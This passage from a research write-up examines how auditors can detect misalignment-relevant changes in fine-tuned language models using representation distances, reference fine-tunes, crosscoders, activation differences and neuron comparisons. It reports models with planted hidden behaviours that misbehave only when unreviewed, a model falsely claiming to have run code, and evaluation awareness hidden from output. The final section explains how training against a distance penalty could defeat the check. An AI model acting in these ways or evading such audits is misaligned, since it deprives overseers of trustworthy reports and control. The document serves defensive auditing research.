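| Evaluation awareness | Probe accuracy, cosine between probe directions, effect of steering | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | None found |

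No published study appears to have used a barcode distance, RTD or NTS to compare checkpoints for any of these three targets. For personas, the closest attempt is an exploratory analysis in the forum study, which correlated many geometric and topological features of the persona cloud with misalignment rates. None remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The closest work using barcode distances is by Malhotra and colleagues, who compared training for helpfulness and harmlessness. Those objectives concern values in a broad sense, but the study did not include a model that had become misaligned or more aware of being tested.

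CKA has a longer record on ordinary tasks, which gives some idea of what a harmless change looks like. Li and colleagues computed CKA at every layer of their four fine-tuned models and found the largest changes in the later layers for every model and task. A drop in CKA in the later layers after training on new data is therefore weak evidence of a change in values or situational awareness.

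## How should a check for goal-relevant change be built?

A check for goal-relevant change has to separate that change from everything else fine-tuning does to a model's activations. Two comparisons can help. The first is between prompts about the property of interest and neutral prompts, using the same pair of checkpoints. The second is between the fine-tuned model being examined (the target) and harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. Both can show that a change is unusual, but other tools are needed to identify what changed.

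### Feature prompts and neutral prompts

The analyst picks a property, such as refusal, and builds a feature set of prompts that differ in that property, for example 375 harmful requests and 375 harmless ones. The neutral set has the same structure but an unrelated contrast, such as cooking questions versus gardening questions. The two sets should have the same number of prompts, with similar lengths and formats, because all of these affect distances. Their representations in the base model should also have a similar spread and effective number of dimensions, or the same drift could produce different scores for each set.

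The analyst then computes each measure between the base model and the target, once on each set, and combines the two results:

excess = ln(distance on the feature set / distance on the neutral set)

If a feature set moved a distance of 12 and the neutral set moved 8, the excess is ln(12/8) ≈ 0.41. The logarithm treats increases and decreases alike, so a feature set that moved twice as far as the neutral set scores 0.69, and one that moved half as far scores −0.69. For CKA, the angle θ can serve as the distance. Barcode distances can be exactly 0, and a plain difference is then safer than a ratio.

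*Automating LLM Auditing with Developmental Interpretability* describes a related test that compares how many sparse autoencoder features change on a task-specific dataset with how many change on a general one.

An excess above 0 is not enough to raise an alarm, because harmful requests may move farther than cooking questions under almost any fine-tuning. Only a group of harmless fine-tunes can show how large the ratio normally is, but *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* treats any ratio above 1 as safety-specific change.

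### Choosing the harmless fine-tunes

The reference models should resemble the target in everything except the change of interest. They should have the same base model and training method, and a similar learning rate and number of steps. Their training data should cover a range of subjects, including the target's own. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct advice are a good example because they match the misaligned models by subject. Each reference model should also be tested behaviorally, since fine-tuning on benign data can weaken refusals.

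Training with several random seeds shows how much the scores vary between runs on the same data, but extra seeds can't replace extra datasets. If an analyst trains on five datasets with four seeds each, and the choice of dataset accounts for nearly all the variation, the 20 runs are about as informative as five runs, one per dataset. Overlapping subsamples of one run's prompts add no reference models.

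A developer who can retrain the target with three seeds can average the scores, and do the same for every reference dataset. If seeds cause most of the variation, this cuts the noise by a factor of about 1.7. An outside auditor usually has only one finished model and must compare it with single reference runs.

### How many harmless fine-tunes are needed?

With *N* harmless fine-tunes, the *p*-value comes from the target's rank:

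*p* = (1 + number of harmless fine-tunes that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If the target is also harmless and comparable to the *N* harmless fine-tunes, its score is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 ranks. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 1/(*N* + 1). With five harmless fine-tunes, that is 0.17, however extreme the target's score. A *p*-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 harmless fine-tunes.

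Most checks produce more than one score. For example, nine layers and three prompt sets (refusal, values and situational awareness) give 27 scores. If these were independent and the analyst tested each at the 5% level, a harmless target would raise at least one false alarm 75% of the time. The usual correction divides 5% by 27, so a score raises an alarm only if *p* ≤ 0.00185. With *N* harmless fine-tunes for comparison, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*N* + 1), so the analyst needs at least 539 of them to reach that threshold.

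A single combined test avoids this problem. The analyst standardizes each of the 27 scores by subtracting its average over the models and dividing by its standard deviation, then keeps only the largest result for each model. The analyst then ranks the target's result among those of the harmless fine-tunes. Because this is one test, 19 harmless fine-tunes are again enough.

| Test | Harmless fine-tunes needed for *p* ≤ 0.05 |
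|---|---|
| One layer and one prompt set, chosen in advance | 19 |
| 27 scores tested separately, with correction | 539 |
| 27 scores for each of five measures tested separately, with correction | 2,699 |
| Largest of all the standardized scores | 19 |

The standardization must treat every model alike, for example by using the average and standard deviation of all 20 models, including the target. If the analyst computes them from only the 19 harmless models, a harmless target will typically be about 5% farther from the average than those models are, which raises the false alarm rate.

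Searching widely also makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, and a goal-relevant change raises one of them by 2 standard deviations. If the analyst chose that score's layer and prompt set in advance, the target would outscore all 19 harmless models 56% of the time. If the analyst searched all 27 scores, it would do so only about 20% of the time. Testing a few well-chosen layers and prompt sets is therefore better than testing all of them.

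With 19 harmless models, a single outlier among them is enough to prevent an alarm. With 39, the target can rank second and still reach a p-value of 0.05, and with 99 it can rank fifth.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, most alarms may be false. If one fine-tune in 100 has a goal-relevant change and the check detects 56% of those, only about 10% of its alarms will be real. An alarm therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't establish that the model is misaligned.

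### Checking the check on planted behaviors

A check that flags nothing is reassuring only if it has a record of catching similar changes. Researchers can build that record by testing the check on models in which they have planted a behavior. *AuditBench*, for example, contains 56 models with planted behaviors, such as opposition to AI regulation, that the models do not disclose when asked.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a design much like the one above but do not measure distances. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form should need fewer parameters to learn to show it openly than a model without it. As controls, they repeat the measurement on models that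 lack the behavior, or with datasets of behaviors that the model is not thought to have.

In their first test, they trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the response. One stopped warning users of obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish these models from five controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters separated all five pairs, with three seeds per model. If each pair had an even chance of being separated correctly, the probability of getting all five right would be 1 in 32.

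Kane and colleagues also looked for behaviors that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of parameters, it reached 64% of its all-parameter score for this behavior, compared with 0% for two control behaviors, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. The contrast is large, but with only two controls, a rank test could not give a *p*-value below 1/3.

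On seven *AuditBench* models, the method worked with training examples that were merely related to the hidden behavior. The control was the original Qwen3-14B. A harmless fine-tune would have been a stricter control, since a model that has already been fine-tuned might learn new behaviors faster for that reason alone.

The method fails if it updates too few parameters, because the model learns nothing, or too many, because the target and control no longer differ. All five Qwen3-8B models struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, even the one with that hidden behavior. That model differed most from its control when 10% to 50% of parameters were updated. The auditor must also know which behavior to suspect, just as an analyst using a feature set must choose a property. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

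### Crosscoders

Some tools can describe a change without a suspect to start from. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns one dictionary of features for both. For any input, each feature has a single strength, which the two models share, and two direction vectors, one for each model. If a feature's vector for the base model has length 0, only the fine-tuned model appears to use it. The usual score is

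Δ = ½ × (1 + (length in chat model − length in base model) / larger of the two lengths)

It is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 for one that both use equally, and 1 for one found only in the chat model.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the original training method, which penalizes the length of each vector, makes shared features look new. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, adding up the two lengths separately encourages features that belong to one model. The penalty can also shrink a real vector to zero. For example, if a feature has strength 1 and the penalty has weight 0.2, the best vector is 0.1 shorter than the true one. A feature with a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model then gets lengths of 0.9 and 0, so Δ is 1 even though the base model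 has the feature.

The other error arises when the crosscoder describes a concept with one feature in the chat model and a different combination of features in the base model. To find both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, where the original method found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of these features failed the test.

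A different training method, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem by keeping only the most active features in each batch instead of penalizing length. The chat-only features it found included ones for false information, personal questions and several distinct triggers of refusal. These describe the change much more specifically than a CKA score does. But neither model contained a planted behavior, so the experiment does not show how often a crosscoder would find a hidden change of goals.

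In work they describe as preliminary, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train a dictionary on the original model, continue training it on the fine-tuned one, and track how the dictionary's features change.

### Activation differences

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that translates the average activation difference into words without needing a dictionary. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes also shows what the training taught, by exaggerating it.

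The test covered 33 models with planted behaviors, built from seven base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts, some to give harmful advice, and some to conceal a secret word, while one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. An AI agent with access to the readings and five exchanges with the models identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases, and in 82% without any exchanges. The best agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39% of cases, using 50 exchanges. The readings alone revealed misaligned training data or odd behavior in three of the six models trained on harmful advice.

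These models were unusually easy cases because their planted behaviors came from narrow datasets in which every example shared a subject. The average difference seems to be a form of overfitting to that subject. Replacing the fine-tuned model's component along this difference with the base model's worsened predictions on the training data and, in two of three models, improved predictions on unrelated text.

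The signal weakened considerably when the researchers added one unrelated text for every ten training examples. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the core topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method is therefore most likely to fail on the broad training that developers use to make most assistants. A distance that compares prompts with one another might still detect a change in those cases, but this would need to be tested on the mixed-data models.

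### Comparing neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, so it can be read without training a dictionary.

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because many fire on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* argues that what a neuron adds is clearer than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

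Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to models with planted backdoors, emergent misalignment, and preferences learned from unrelated data. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, and fine-tuning appeared to reuse functions that the neurons already had. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

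Comparing individual neurons can also reveal changes that a rotation-invariant distance ignores by design, such as functions moving from some neurons to others. This comparison requires each neuron to keep its identity through fine-tuning, which is more plausible for a short run than for a long one.

### Other tools for auditors

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Agents given such descriptions also outperformed baselines at investigating an intentionally misaligned model. The method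 explains single activations, so comparing checkpoints would require comparing their descriptions.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two more methods on *AuditBench*. One keeps only the dominant direction of the difference between two models' weights, to isolate the planted behavior. The other amplifies the differences between the two models' next-word predictions and doesn't require access to the weights.

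### What a distance adds

The main advantage of a distance over these tools is that it takes little compute. A feature set and a neutral set of 750 prompts each, at 50 tokens per prompt, contain 75,000 tokens in total. Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens just to check the features their crosscoder found. Running the prompts through a base model, a target and 19 harmless fine-tunes takes about 1.6 million tokens. Training those 19 models takes far more compute, but a developer can reuse them for every later fine-tune with a similar recipe.

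CKA, RSA, RTD and barcodes can also compare models with different architectures, because they use only the distances or inner products within each cloud. Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires both to have the same number of coordinates. Distances are no longer the only way to compare across architectures, because Anthropic has extended the search for differing features to models with different architectures. This ability matters little here, since a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's architecture. It could matter for a model distilled into a new architecture, but the harmless reference models would then need that architecture too.

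The corresponding weakness is that a distance doesn't show what changed. An unusual score on the refusal prompts could mean that the model refuses less, refuses more, or now distinguishes harmful requests by topic. The long bars of SRTD-lite at least point to particular pairs of prompts, but someone still has to interpret them. Persona vectors, probes and projections onto a refusal direction are more specific if the analyst knows which property to measure.

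| Method | What it requires | What it produces | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance with reference group | Chosen prompts, about 19 or more harmless fine-tunes | A *p*-value | Does not describe the change |
| Fine-tuning a fraction of parameters | A suspected behavior, controls | How readily the model learns the behavior | Sensitive to the fraction chosen |
| Crosscoder | Activations from millions of tokens | Features specific to one model | Can present shared features as new |
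| Activation difference | Shared coordinates | Words and exaggerated text | Broad or mixed training data |
| Neuron comparison | Matching neurons | Neurons whose role changed | Weaker than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text |

A low-compute first step would be to run the distance check on every fine-tune and apply the descriptive tools to those that stand out. Activation differences take little enough compute to run on every fine-tune as well, and they capture the shared shifts that most distances discard.

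### When topology becomes a training target

The check assumes that nobody trained the target to score well on it. Two methods from 2026 bring topology into fine-tuning itself.

Pan, Xu and Peng (2026), in *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, use the minimum spanning tree in the training objective. For each batch, they combine vectors for the prompts and correct answers into one cloud. They find the tree's links that join a prompt to an answer, and reward the model for moving from prompt to answer in the direction of those links. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinary fine-tune 58.4% of the time, and the toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.38.

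Topology may contribute less than it could because the prompt vectors come from the model's last layer and the answer vectors from its input embeddings. If the two groups are far apart, the tree has only one link between them, so the extra objective affects only one prompt per batch. Even so, Pan and colleagues report better results with the tree's links than with random or nearest-neighbor links.

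*TopoTuner* (Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues, 2026) uses barcodes to decide which weights to train. It treats each row of an attention weight matrix as a point and computes the Wasserstein distance between the matrix's barcodes before and after a first fine-tuning run. In later runs, it freezes the matrices with the largest or smallest distances. It can also stop training once the distances level off. The method beat LoRA in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, and took 20.4% less time than full fine-tuning on average.

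Neither method trains a model to keep its activation barcodes close to the base model's, but both influence what a topological check would measure. In the method of Erol and colleagues, a frozen matrix has a distance of 0 from its original version, however much the rest of the model changes. A low average distance over all the matrices would then partly reflect which ones were frozen.

A direct penalty on barcode distance would be a greater problem. In the four-prompt example, swapping harmless prompt B with harmful prompt C leaves the barcode unchanged, so the penalty would be 0. Training could therefore rearrange which requests the model treats as harmful without increasing the penalty. Similarly, Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce almost any CKA values while keeping their accuracy. After training with a penalty on a distance, a small distance shows that the penalty worked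 and is no longer independent evidence that the model's goals stayed the same.

Training the harmless fine-tunes with the same penalty would make the *p*-value valid again, but it would not restore the check's ability to detect a change, because the penalty would compress every model's score. An analyst could switch to a measure not used in training, but CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA all depend on the same inner products, so a penalty on one is likely to affect the others. Behavioral tests or a comparison of neurons would be more independent, unless the developer has also trained against them.
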